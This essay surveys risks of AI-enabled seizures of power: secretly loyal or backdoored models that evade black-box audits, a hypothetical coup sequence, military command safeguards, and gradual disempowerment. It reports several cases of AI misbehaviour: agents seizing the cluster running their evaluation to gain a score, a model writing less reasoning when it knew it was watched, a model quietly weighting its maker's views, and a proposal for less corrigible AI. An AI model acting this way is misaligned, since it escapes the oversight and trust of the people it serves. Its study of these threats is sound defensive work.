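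The history of AI safety is encouraging, but it is a single case, chosen as an example after the field had succeeded, and it is too early to know whether the field will achieve its aim. Forethought reckons that work on flourishing can still have very high expected value after a 90% discount for problems that superintelligence might solve anyway. If the work had a 100-fold advantage in scale, that discount would reduce it to 10-fold, while a 99% discount would eliminate it. No evidence clearly favours one discount over the other.

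Time may be the most serious constraint. Building the fields of AI safety and governance took many years, and Forethought accepts that work in the most neglected areas looks better if AGI is at least three years away. If Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is roughly right, a new academic field of digital minds might not be ready in time, but a clause in a space treaty or a public commitment by an AI company still could be.

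Short timelines also favour working on the challenges that arrive first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one of these is people seizing power, which could happen before AI is capable of taking over by itself. A president or the head of an AI company already has some power, whereas an AI system acting alone would have to start with none.

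## The case for putting seizures of power first

A president who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers to carry out illegal orders, officials to process them and police to arrest the opposition. Any of these people can refuse. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by one person or a small group that relies on AI in place of such supporters. It could happen even if nothing goes wrong with the AI, because it only requires AI that does what the people controlling it want, which every developer is trying to build. The case for working on this first is that AI may replace the people who could refuse before anyone has designed AI that would refuse to help with a coup.

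### Why coups have needed so many people

Plotters can seize power with a small part of the army. 80,000 Hours mentions several cases in which a few battalions did so by persuading other forces not to intervene. But plotters still need those battalions, and they have to approach some people in advance, any of whom might report them. If each person has a 97% chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others, the plot stays secret 74% of the time with 10 people and less than 5% of the time with 100. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because each wants to end up on the winning side, so a plot may spread or collapse faster than this suggests. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

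Large, lawful organisations depend on cooperation too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Anyone running an organisation of that size has to convince its staff that the work is at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, a small group could do as much without having to convince anyone.

### What AI would change

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways to replace human supporters with AI. A leader could staff the army and government with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build systems that secretly serve her. Or a few insiders could have sole use of the most capable AI and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

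AI staff can be made loyal to a leader without any deception. 80,000 Hours describes a "flawed command structure", in which a military trains its AI systems to obey a head of state or an official instead of the law. This could happen almost by accident, since an army that buys robots will want them to follow orders and may not specify which orders they should refuse. Stefan Torges of Forethought expects governments to use frontier AI in the military, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where their powers already face the fewest checks. Companies can't enforce limits on those uses, and legislatures largely can't see them.

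Secret loyalties are harder to notice. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) urges machine-learning researchers to study the problem. It calls whoever a model secretly serves its "principal", which could be an executive, a company or a foreign government. Customers and critics can object if a developer states in a model spec that its AI will favour the company, but not if they don't know about the loyalty.

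*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes three levels of hidden influence. Political bias is the least worrying because ordinary tests can detect it fairly easily. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only in particular circumstances, is more serious and already feasible. The worst is a model that looks for ways to help its principal in any situation. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the awareness and agency for this. That view may already be out of date, because OpenAI's agents took over the cluster running their evaluation shortly afterwards, though those agents were pursuing a score and had no principal.

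Something that looks like a loyalty can also arise without anyone intending it. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows that a widely used model can give one person's opinions special weight without telling its users, though it proves nothing about anyone's motives.

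Exclusive access depends on how fast AI improves, which Davidson studied before he turned to coups (Filan, 2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). If a company is three months ahead and progress becomes ten times faster, its lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. During those three months, its leaders might have superhuman help with weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking that nobody else could match. With a big enough advantage in hacking, they could disable many military AI systems at once or turn them against the government. 80,000 Hours also considers a more speculative route, in which a group with a huge lead persuades others to give up power or quickly builds a secret army.

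### How money and information could help

Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration, which covers other routes besides a coup. Some people might become so rich that governments can't restrain them, and the public might not understand what is happening in time to object. Experts consulted by 80,000 Hours disagree about which route matters most, but each can make the others worse. Control of a government brings money and influence over the news, money buys political influence, and a confused public is less able to organise against a coup or concentrated wealth.

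No company today earns 1% of world output. Suppose one started at 1% and doubled its output every year while everyone else's grew by 5%. It would produce more than half of the total after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen. Reaching 99% would require the company to keep its advantage for fourteen years without anyone copying its technology, taxing it heavily or shutting it down, so 80,000 Hours is right to call this route speculative. But a company would become hard to regulate long before it reached 99%.

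Interference with what people know is the least studied of these dynamics. Some of it would be deliberate, such as a lobbying campaign that used AI to study each member of Congress and offer help with re-election. Some of it might be unintended, because events could move so fast that only people with the best AI could keep up. The damage could also come early, and if voters and legislators can no longer work out what is going on, they will struggle to oppose anything that follows.

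The story of Apex AI, a fictional company whose merger the president failed to block, ends without a coup. By 2035 its executives could seize the government's AI council and dictate terms to other countries, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and decide what information the other council members see. A rule requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup would not prevent this, because nobody gives an order that looks like part of a coup.

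Whatever the route, the result could be very hard to reverse. Strikes and uprisings work because rulers need workers and soldiers, and rulers who could use AI instead wouldn't. AI systems could also go on enforcing a dictator's wishes indefinitely after the dictator's death. A brutal government today may lose a war or fall behind its rivals, but a government with no rivals wouldn't face either risk. Democracies usually keep small extremist groups from power by requiring broad support. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what such groups can do without that limit.

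### One coup from start to finish

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the example of autonomous military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. 80,000 Hours describes how a loyalty might get into such machines, by passing from one generation of AI to the next. Put together, the two accounts make a sequence with several points at which someone could step in:

1. A company automates its AI research. Fewer employees now understand how it makes new models, and a handful of executives use the best ones first. Sharing those models with outside bodies at this stage would prevent a large gap from opening.
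2. An executive secretly arranges for a model to serve him. Strict limits on who can change the training process, with logs that nobody can alter, could stop him or expose him. They have to apply to executives as well as junior staff.
3. The model helps to build its successors, which inherit the loyalty. Outside auditors could still catch it, but they have to use their own tools, because any AI that the company lends them might share the loyalty.
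4. The armed forces buy systems built on these models, perhaps in a hurry because they fear a rival country. A government could insist on evidence that the models have no hidden goals, and buy from several companies.
5. The army comes to depend on them. Independent monitoring could block suspicious actions, and officers could keep human units in the places that matter most in a coup.
6. The machines seize the capital. The remaining forces then have to decide whether to resist, and clear orders in advance to defend the constitution would make resistance more likely.
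7. The new ruler extends his power. Controlling one government is still a long way from controlling everything, and other countries, companies and institutions may be able to resist.

The first three steps happen inside a company, and retraining a model can reverse them. From the fifth step on, stopping the plot could require fighting.

Imperfect checks can together give good protection, but only if they fail independently. If five independent checks each have a 40% chance of catching the plot, it gets past all five about 8% of the time. If they all rely on the same company's AI and that AI is disloyal, they may all fail together, and the plot could succeed up to 60% of the time. Independence is hard to achieve because the executive in this scenario may be able to tamper with several of the checks himself.

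### Auditing models for hidden goals

Auditors can question a model (black-box testing), examine its internal workings, or check its training data. Results so far suggest that questioning alone isn't enough.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues used models in which researchers had deliberately installed hidden objectives. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that auditors who didn't know what to look for had mixed success when they questioned the models directly with realistic levels of access. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models of three sizes to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances but otherwise behave like normal assistants. They ran several black-box methods, including automated auditing, at five levels of auditor knowledge. Auditors who didn't know which politician was involved could hardly tell the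 models from ordinary ones. Knowing the politician helped, but detection stayed low. Direct questioning never worked, while checks on the training data did better.

The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. The loyalty was also narrow, and nobody has publicly shown that current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when and how to help its principal. So the experiment is good evidence that auditors shouldn't trust a clean result from black-box tests, but weak evidence that anyone could build the kind of loyalty a coup would need.

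Checking the training data can also miss a loyalty, because a model can sometimes pick up a trait from data that looks harmless. Researchers could instead examine the model's internals to see whether it treats one person or organisation as having special authority over what it does. This approach is attractive because the question is fairly precise. But even a model with no such loyalty contains a lot of information about famous people, and researchers may find it hard to distinguish that information from loyalty.

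Auditors looking for secret loyalties have an advantage over people searching for misalignment in general, because a loyalty has to benefit someone. They can list the people and organisations with the means and motive, put the model in situations where a candidate's interests are at stake, and compare its behaviour when the situation involves someone similar instead. The list can't be too long, because testing 1,000 candidates with a 1% false-alarm rate per test would flag about ten innocent ones. But few people could plausibly corrupt a frontier model and then use it to take over a country, so a short list might cover most of the danger.

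In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee sorts secret loyalties by how wide a range of conditions triggers them and by how fully the attacker specifies the model's actions in advance. He worries that someone who can tamper with training data could instil such a loyalty. A commenter on his post questions whether "loyalty" is the right word, since applications built on language models lack the continuity that people have. That lack may matter less than it seems, because a disposition in a model's weights is present in every conversation and every copy, so the model can favour its principal consistently without remembering having done so before.

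The defences that Banerjee and Aarne consider are securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model and monitoring it in use, and all of them remain significantly underdeveloped. They doubt that the market will pay for the work and want the US government to take four steps. Intelligence agencies would test the security of AI companies while private specialists tried to corrupt frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary security standards. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre for companies and agencies to share information about threats. Government research agencies would hire three programme managers to fund work on detection, security and control. Most of this is ordinary cybersecurity policy, which may make it easier to pass than policy explicitly about coups.

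The auditing organisation on Forethought's project list would also test whether a secretly loyal model could sabotage the audit itself. Companies don't currently have to pass this kind of audit, so Forethought suggests a law requiring them to demonstrate that a frontier model has no hidden goals. No company could meet a strict version of that requirement with present methods. A government could begin by requiring access for auditors and raise the standard as the methods improve.

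### Rules, access and suppliers

The other safeguards depend on AI companies and governments, and some of them ask powerful people to limit their own power.

Rules against misuse are mostly up to the companies. They could train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with seizures of power, and hire people to look for loopholes in the model spec. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models already has a passage on preserving important societal structures. But there is no agreement on the hard cases. Forethought asks whether a model should refuse to help with an apparent power grab that breaks no law, and what it should do about laws that nobody enforces or that an illegitimate government passed. A published rule constrains customers, but an executive with enough access could still train a version of the model without it. To prevent this, companies would need to require several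 people's approval for such a change and ensure that the chief executive could not overrule them.

Sharing access would reduce the advantage of a few insiders. Companies would release their best capabilities widely when that was safe, and otherwise share them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Governments and companies could also write contracts that prevented either from gaining too much influence over the other, and build data centres in democracies outside the United States. But outsiders first need to know which systems exist. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them, so 80,000 Hours wants them to disclose what their systems can do and how they use them.

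Governments can buy critical systems from several suppliers, but whether this helps depends on how many of those systems a coup requires. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of selling disloyal systems. A government that buys everything from one supplier has a 10% chance of a disloyal army. If it buys equally from three, the chance that at least two are disloyal is only 2.8%, but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 27%. Three suppliers are therefore much safer than one if a coup requires most of the army, but more dangerous if a third is enough because the rest would stand by. A few battalions have been enough in past coups, so it is essential that the other systems resist without waiting for instructions, which may never come.

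Between August 2022 and August 2023, the number of AI contracts at the US Department of Defense rose from 254 to 657, and their potential value from $269 million to $4.3 billion. The number of contracts is a poor measure of how much a government depends on particular suppliers, because many contractors can build on the same model. If that model is disloyal, all of their products may be too. Officials would need a record of which model each critical system uses. They should also avoid buying a system and the tools for testing it from the same company.

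### What employees can do

Much of this depends on insiders telling someone when a rule is broken. 80,000 Hours recommends that legislators give them stronger legal protection, because this makes conspiracies riskier and concerns harder for executives to suppress. The protection becomes less useful as companies automate their research, because they have fewer employees who could witness a violation. Forethought suggests a safe haven for AI systems that report on their own company, but whether developers should train AI to inform on people is one of the disputed questions about model specs.

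Employees can also refuse to work. Forethought's proposed coalition of machine-learning staff would set conditions for joining a government AI project. For example, it would require that the project's model spec aim to align the AI with US law, that the AI refuse to help with blatant power grabs, and that outsiders be able to verify both. Members could set similar conditions for companies, with red lines on power grabs, dangerous safety practices and poor security. The coalition would also advise whistleblowers and collect information that individual members might not feel safe publishing.

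The conditions are deliberately modest, so a government that rejected them would have to explain why it wanted an AI that might help with a coup. Forethought thinks they could still provide most of the benefit.

Employees will lose this power as AI takes over their work. If 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers walk out while people do all the research, the company loses about 30% of its research capacity. Once AI does 90% of the research, the company loses only about 3% from the same walkout. The July 2026 letter on pacing showed that employees of frontier companies can organise, but giving up a job is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter.

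No such coalition seems to exist yet. Forethought thinks a former machine-learning researcher should set it up, ideally with someone who has run campaigns, and start by recruiting a few influential members. It warns that the coalition could backfire or drift into other causes. A group that took positions on every political controversy, for instance, would lose many of the people whose refusal would matter in an emergency.

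### If power stays dispersed anyway

Power may not become so concentrated. No country today produces more than a quarter of world output. AI might not get much better than people at persuasion, and an intelligence explosion might be weak or never happen. If progress came to depend more on running models for longer than on expensive training, more companies could compete at the frontier. Voters, courts and the media would also resist. A would-be dictator who suspected that an AI was misaligned might hesitate to give it control of an army.

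The evidence on an intelligence explosion is mixed, given the estimates of *r* and the uncertainty about computing power discussed earlier. Without one, a company head would find it much harder to pull ahead of everyone else. But a head of state with an obedient robot army needs only to control existing systems, not to get ahead of anyone. The objection therefore weakens the case for safeguards such as sharing access more than the case for rules on military AI.

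### Whether concentrated power would be safer

Some people think concentrated power would reduce other risks. A developer with no competitors wouldn't have to cut corners on safety. A single dominant country would have no rival to fight a major war with, and if only one group had dangerous AI, terrorists couldn't use it to make biological weapons.

The model from the case for human control shows roughly how large these benefits would have to be. It treats the value of the future as *c*, the chance that people keep control, times *g*, how well the future goes if they do. Suppose a single authority raised *c* from 0.7 to 0.85, halving the risk of AI takeover. That would be worthwhile only if *g* under this authority were at least 82% of what it would be with dispersed power. Anyone who thinks dictatorship would lose more than about 18% of the future's value should therefore reject the trade.

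People disagree about how much would be lost under a dictatorship. AI might make everyone rich, and rulers who knew they could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture. The ruler might even be kind. 80,000 Hours doesn't find these arguments very persuasive, because people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and even a well-meaning ruler would be tempted to ignore other people's interests once they became inconvenient. A benevolent dictatorship would also reflect fewer values and ways of life, so it would be less likely to notice its own moral mistakes.

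The benefits are doubtful too, because someone has to get to that position first. If everyone believes that the winner will rule, they will take greater risks to win. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the paper, added that a coup would probably make AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they would struggle to use people to keep that AI under control. The same reader granted that if the AI then handed power back to them, that would be some evidence that alignment was working, but this evidence would come only after the AI had seized power.

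Preventing a single group from monopolising AI could create new risks if it put dangerous abilities in more people's hands. A terrorist group needs only one model that will help it, so each additional copy without safeguards adds to the danger. This is a good argument against publishing the most dangerous models, but a weaker one against giving them to a few courts, legislators and auditors. Several measures don't involve this trade-off. Audits for hidden goals, for instance, would make both coups and AI takeover harder, and better security would help keep models away from terrorists.

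### Efforts that could backfire

Publicity about coups might give people the idea of attempting one, as 80,000 Hours warns. It might also start a scramble for power, because if every leader expects the others to try to seize it, each has a reason to move first. People who hope to gain from concentrated power might also organise against the safeguards once they understood them.

Technical research has a similar problem. To test an audit, researchers need models with hidden loyalties, and the methods for building them could help someone create a real one. When a reader raised this about *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, one of its authors replied that researchers could build test models and publish what they learned without describing how they made them. That seems sensible, though it makes results harder for other teams to check. 80,000 Hours favours work that power-seekers can't easily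 use, such as audits and transparency rules, over detailed accounts of how a coup might succeed. It also suggests less hostile language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs".

Efforts to prevent a seizure of power might fail, because if one company suddenly had vastly superior AI, its leaders might decide what happened next. But nearly everyone stands to lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are now powerful, because only a few of them can win. That gives legislators, generals and rival companies a selfish reason to support safeguards while no one knows who would win.

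### Company heads or heads of state

Among people who worry about deliberate seizures of power, some think the main danger is the head of an AI company and others think it is a head of state. The disagreement matters because a measure against one can strengthen the other. Government oversight makes it harder for a company to hide that its AI is loyal to the company's head, but it could also give officials more control over the AI. Suppose a law cuts the risk from companies from 4% to 2% but raises the risk from the government from 2% to 4%. The total risk would still be 6%.

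A head of state already commands an army and can keep its AI programmes secret. He could openly ask for systems that obey him, and reliable machines might be all he needs. A company head has no army, so her plan depends on getting disloyal AI systems into someone else's army or on a very large lead in capability. But she would have the best AI before anyone else and might be able to influence how it was trained.

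Whether company leaders or heads of state are more dangerous probably depends on the speed of progress. If AI improves gradually and robots replace soldiers over many years, no company is likely to get far enough ahead to defeat a state, and a head of state has more opportunity. A sudden intelligence explosion inside one company would favour its leaders, at least until the government noticed and took control. Nobody knows which will happen, so it makes sense to favour measures that constrain both groups.

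AI systems that obey the law instead of any individual would do that, if developers could build them. But people disagree about what the law requires, especially in a crisis. After a disputed election, two candidates might each claim to be the lawful president and order the same robots to secure the capital. Human officers would look to the courts, to Congress and to one another. Developers would have to decide in advance whose ruling the robots should accept, and that decision could determine who governed the country.

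## The case for redesigning institutions before AI replaces human labour

Citizens could lose most of their influence without anyone seizing power. Suppose a government raises its money from data centres instead of wages, and uses AI systems to process its paperwork and patrol its streets. Elections would still take place on schedule, but ministers who ignored voters would no longer risk strikes, tax revolts or mass resignations, so over time they would have less reason to listen. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. People who prioritise this problem want to redesign institutions while citizens can still bargain over the new design.

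### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) argues that companies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create things and pass them on. Once AI can do these jobs more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to use it, through steps that can each be lawful and sensible for whoever takes them. For example, a company that keeps paying people for the same work loses business to one that uses AI.

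Losses in one area can also cause losses in the others. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) points out that money pays for political campaigns and media platforms, political rules determine which industries make a profit, and culture affects what people buy and vote for. The state probably matters most, because a government that still answered to its citizens could tax the profits from AI, share them out and regulate the media.

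Taxes are the easiest part of this to quantify. If taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue, a tax strike by half of all workers costs it 40% of its income. If they supply 10%, the same strike costs it 5%, which many governments could ignore.

### Dean Ball and the balance of power

Dean Ball made the political part of the argument in September 2026, in the founding essay of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. The team asks how a free society should change so that people keep their rights and agency once transformative AI arrives. Ball, who says the views are his alone, thinks this is the largest and hardest category of risk in the long run. He argues that rulers have always depended on people's labour and consent, and that AI could end this dependence.

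Ball takes the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who used it for written guarantees that nobody has the power to enforce. The American founders' solution was to set powerful people and institutions against one another. Ball notes that they borrowed their metaphors from Newton's physics, and a solar system contains bodies of very different sizes. He therefore doesn't want to spread AI as widely as possible. Power would be too dispersed if any malicious person could easily harm thousands of others, and too concentrated if one company or a few could control the economy.

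The essay lists six principles for the team's work:

- People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even when this costs some security or economic growth.
- People who misuse AI should be responsible for what they do with it.
- A small class of serious risks needs collective action, which should be as narrow as possible.
- Where it can, the law should strengthen individuals and small organisations instead of centralising power.
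- Human institutions should continue to direct world affairs, even if they evolve into forms that seem alien today.
- When an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders, someone should be able to trace it to a responsible person or organisation. People should still be free to use AI anonymously in many settings.

Ball admits that the principles conflict with one another, and the last one also conflicts with itself. A system that can trace a dangerous action to its owner has to record who the owner is, and a government could use those records against critics.

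OpenAI sells access to AI, so it would benefit from principles that favour wide access and narrow regulation. It is also one of the organisations that any balance of power would have to restrain. The essay rejects control of the economy by one company or an oligopoly, but none of its six principles mentions AI companies. Ball's argument about labour and consent doesn't depend on who employs him, but his employer is a reason to be more suspicious of his judgement about how much collective action is enough. People outside the industry should probably do some of this work.

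Redesigning institutions may sound too vague to work on, but researchers have made progress by splitting it into narrower design problems.

### Government without people who can refuse

During South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, several military commanders refused orders. In Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Stefan Torges says this probably prevented a much greater catastrophe. AI systems that simply obeyed would remove that check, along with the protection that slow bureaucracies give people. A leader who wants to prosecute thousands of opponents currently needs investigators to search their records and lawyers to prepare the cases, but AI could do much of this work cheaply.

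The US government already uses frontier AI for sensitive work. Torges cites reports that the government used Anthropic's Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets during fighting with Iran. Government contracts often forbid companies to retain any data, so a developer may have no way to check what officials do with its model. Torges thinks the risk from government use is about as important as misalignment, but that far fewer people work on it.

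Armies show most clearly how the check could disappear. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, published in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in October 2026, Torges describes pilots who each direct several drones in place of human wingmen. The next step is a lead drone that directs a swarm by itself. Armies could in principle keep adding layers until one person commands everything. Suppose control of 30% of the army is enough to take a capital. If command is split equally among 1,000 officers, 300 of them have to cooperate, but if it is split equally among ten, only three do.

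Nuclear weapons already put enormous force in very few hands, so Torges looks at how countries guard them:

| Safeguard | Nuclear example | Equivalent for an automated army | Likely reaction of commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only on genuine orders | Launch codes | Cryptographic signatures on every order | Accept it, because it protects their control |
| Limit the damage from one failure | No single crew controls the whole arsenal | Separate command systems for each region or service, with software from different suppliers | Accept it in some cases, since it makes the force less integrated |
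| Check orders from the top | Some launches need two people | Several independent signatures, and refusal of plainly illegal orders | Resist it, because it limits them |

The first safeguard works less well for an army than for a missile. A missile crew only has to pass on a launch order, so everyone down the line can check that it came from the top. An army's command system has to turn "take this island" into thousands of smaller orders, which it signs with its own key. If someone corrupts that system, the machines below it will receive bad orders with valid signatures.

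The third safeguard would protect citizens the most, but it is the least likely to be adopted. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, three officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 had to agree before it could fire a nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. But an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and every attempt to require someone else's approval has failed. Torges's main hope is that legislators will insist on a second signature for an automated army because it could be used against them. He cites a US law under which the military can act in certain domestic emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction only if the defense secretary and the attorney general both agree. That is a weak model because the president can dismiss both of them, so a stronger version would need a signature from someone the president can't remove.

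Torges also wants Congress to write rules for AI in government more generally. Only a Defense Department directive now governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. A statute could limit how much autonomous force one person may command and require weapons to stop working in certain places. Other rules could make agencies log their use of AI, keep the logs as federal records and send warnings about suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. AI systems should in principle be easier to audit than officials because they write out their reasoning. That advantage may not last, since OpenAI's Astra wrote down much less when testers told it someone was reading.

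These proposals could feasibly become law. Congress passes few bills, but it has to pass one for the military and one for the intelligence agencies every year, and members can add provisions to them. The main drawback is that rules may slow the government's use of AI. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that delay is also dangerous, because a government that falls behind may automate in a rush during a crisis. Torges accepts that safeguards are worth little if a democracy then loses to a foreign rival, so he favours those that reduce its capability the least.

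### What an AI system should refuse to do

If AI systems replace officials who could refuse orders, someone has to decide which orders the systems should refuse. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), developers of systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have concentrated on goals such as following users' instructions. An alternative is law-following AI, which would obey the law even when instructed to break it. It is still an open question which laws such a system should follow, and how confident it should be that an action is illegal before refusing.

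Davidson's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (2026) illustrates this difficulty with a scenario. In the summary published by Forethought, General Rennick commands a corps of robots and drones through an AI system, and orders the system to secure the Capitol. He supplies a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch. The memo is authentic and concludes that the deployment would be lawful under the Insurrection Act. The AI finds the reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the act. The head of the office is an associate of Rennick's, but the AI lacks this information.

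If the AI defers to the memo, a general can stage a coup with the help of one corrupt lawyer. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it overrules a legitimate legal authority and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 lawful orders for every illegal one, and the AI wrongly rejects 1% of the lawful ones. It would then block ten lawful orders for each coup it stopped, which no army would accept if its rejections were final.

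A rejection doesn't have to be final, though. The Insurrection Act requires a public proclamation before troops deploy at home, as Torges points out, and an AI could check for one without making any legal judgement. If it found none, it could hold the order and alert a court or congressional leaders outside the general's control. Each of the ten mistakes would then delay an order instead of blocking it. This seems better than deferring or refusing, but a delay could be serious in a real emergency. The check also wouldn't stop a president who was behind the coup, because he could issue the proclamation himself.

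Requiring AIs to obey the law may not be enough either. In another of Davidson's scenarios, the US military is already fully automated, and an AI receives a lawful, verified order to combine all of the military's command systems into one terminal. Anyone who later held the terminal, including a thief, could direct the whole force. Torges finds no legal barrier to such a change in the United States, so a law-following AI would carry it out. An AI that refused would disobey a legitimate government despite having no evidence of bad intent. Davidson offers no solution, but Congress could remove this dilemma by banning such terminals before anyone can build one.

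Many cases like these need an answer before governments automate much more, and governments will replace a model that refuses too often with one that doesn't. The first project on Forethought's list is an independent organisation to test AI character, meaning the traits and dispositions that a developer wants its models to have. It would compare each company's model spec with how its models behave, including in long conversations and when many AI systems interact. Researchers also need to know what happens when every model follows the same rule. A refusal rule shared by all suppliers would be predictable, but a flaw in it would affect every system at once.

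### Why the first model specs may last

AI companies treat their model specs as temporary. OpenAI writes its spec for models up to about three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to make important changes to Claude's constitution. James Tillman of Forethought argues in *Stickiness in AI behavioral design* that the behaviour they describe could last much longer, for four reasons:

- Training data. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of old ones. In experiments, student models have picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers removed every example of the teacher acting on them.
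- Company habits. A spec reflects agreement between lawyers, engineers, executives and others, and billions of conversations have revealed its faults. A company that rewrites it has to negotiate again and risk faults nobody has seen.
- Users and software. OpenAI had trouble retiring its model GPT-4o because people were used to its manner. Businesses also build products that rely on a model refusing certain requests.
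- Public expectations. If everyone knows that AI models are impartial between politicians, a government that demands a partisan one will face a scandal.

Each of these has limits. Developers can probably correct an obvious, specific behaviour with new training data, though a broad attitude may be harder to change. Habits can't constrain uses of AI that don't exist yet, which may be the most important. Public expectations probably protect good rules more than bad ones. Tillman doesn't claim to know how strong the overall effect is.

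He is most worried about an intelligence explosion in which new models replace old ones every few weeks. Exhausted staff might keep the existing spec because it seemed safe, and rules written for an office assistant would then govern a superintelligence. AI could help rewrite the rules, but staff who suspected it was misaligned would not want it editing its own rules.

Tillman recommends writing alternative specs in advance and training smaller internal models on them, so that a company could switch quickly. One of his candidates would make AI less corrigible, meaning less willing to accept human correction, and have it act more on its own view of what is good. He thinks the best futures may need such AI, but people who put human control first would probably consider it dangerous even to have this option ready.

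His other recommendation is easier to accept. Companies should look out for "wet cement" moments, when a new use of AI has no norms yet and the first version may set them. For example, AI agents rarely deal with people other than their users. A Claude model running a vending machine might give an absurdly good deal to a customer who asks nicely, or it might bargain very hard. Nobody has decided how honest such agents should be with the people they deal with, and whoever launches the first popular ones may set the standard by accident.

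### Who would govern a superintelligence project

A government might build superintelligence through a single national project, either alone or with other countries. Whoever governed that project could have more power than any institution in history, and most of the rules would probably come from a plan drafted in a hurry. Torges expects a crisis to prompt such a project, and in a crisis governments tend to use whatever templates exist. He wants someone to write a good template now, with several parties on the governing board, outside audits, oversight that works with classified material, and guaranteed access so that no single company controls the system.

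MacAskill and Rose Hadshar take Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network in the 1960s, as a possible model. As MacAskill explains in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, the countries involved began with interim agreements. They started negotiating definitive agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join because they weren't accepting American terms for ever.

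Sharing control could also protect against a member that turns authoritarian. MacAskill told Wiblin that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of doing so, but that a whole coalition is unlikely to. If each of five members independently had a 20% chance, a national project would have a 20% chance of ending up under an authoritarian government. In a coalition that decides by majority, at least three members would have to turn, which has about a 6% chance. But if one country hosts all the data centres and could seize them, the risk returns to 20%. The location of the data centres may therefore matter as much as the distribution of votes. MacAskill also thinks that several countries writing an AI's constitution together would be less likely to make it loyal to one head of state. Forethought studied this kind of project mainly as a safer alternative to an American one, without claiming that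 it is the best option overall.

MacAskill recommends a reauthorisation clause for such institutions, under which they lapse unless renewed. A member that profits from a bad arrangement then has to persuade the others to continue it, whereas without the clause it could keep the arrangement by blocking reform. The clause also makes it less risky to start with an imperfect design.

Renewal can become a formality, however. Congress has repeatedly extended surveillance powers that it first passed as temporary measures. A lapse may also be dangerous if the institution is guarding a superintelligence, which won't disappear when the agreement expires. The clause would have to specify who takes control of the model and the data centres in the meantime. And an institution that commanded an obedient superintelligence could ignore its expiry date, which is a good reason to settle, before the project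 begins, what the AI should refuse to do.

Intelsat's timetable would also be far too slow. Its final agreement took nine years to come into force, which would mean 90 years of change if technology advanced ten times faster than it does now. A review that began when AI reached a specified level of ability would work better than one on a fixed date, although it would depend on tests that a capable model might recognise as such.

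### How lawmaking could keep pace

Congress already struggles to keep up. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim thinks political dysfunction will probably stop a federal AI bill in 2026, even if its compromise is worth making. The thirtyfold speed-up that Finnveden considers in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) would be far harder to handle, since world output would double in a year.

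One response is to slow everything else down. Finnveden suggests a norm that technology and the economy should never advance more than about five times as fast as in 2023. He also suggests that no country should start an intelligence explosion unless most other countries agree or someone else has already started one. A third idea is a constitutional convention that would meet once AI reached a certain level of ability. It might have 1,000 members, drawn from countries in proportion to their population, and spend its first year deciding how to handle the rest of the transition.

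The convention probably wouldn't work without the speed limit. At 30 times today's pace, 30 years' worth of change would happen in its first year, and the members could end up answering questions that no longer mattered. At five times today's pace, they would face five years' worth, roughly what governments deal with between elections. But countries would need a way to check that others were keeping to the limit, and the tools for that are still immature.

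Governments could instead work faster. Torges wants legislators and judges to have training, technical staff and AI tools built for their work. He would also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical questions. In the long run, he thinks countries may need new constitutions that allow voting, lawmaking and judicial review to run at machine speed. He admits he has no great answers for how to do this while preserving democratic values.

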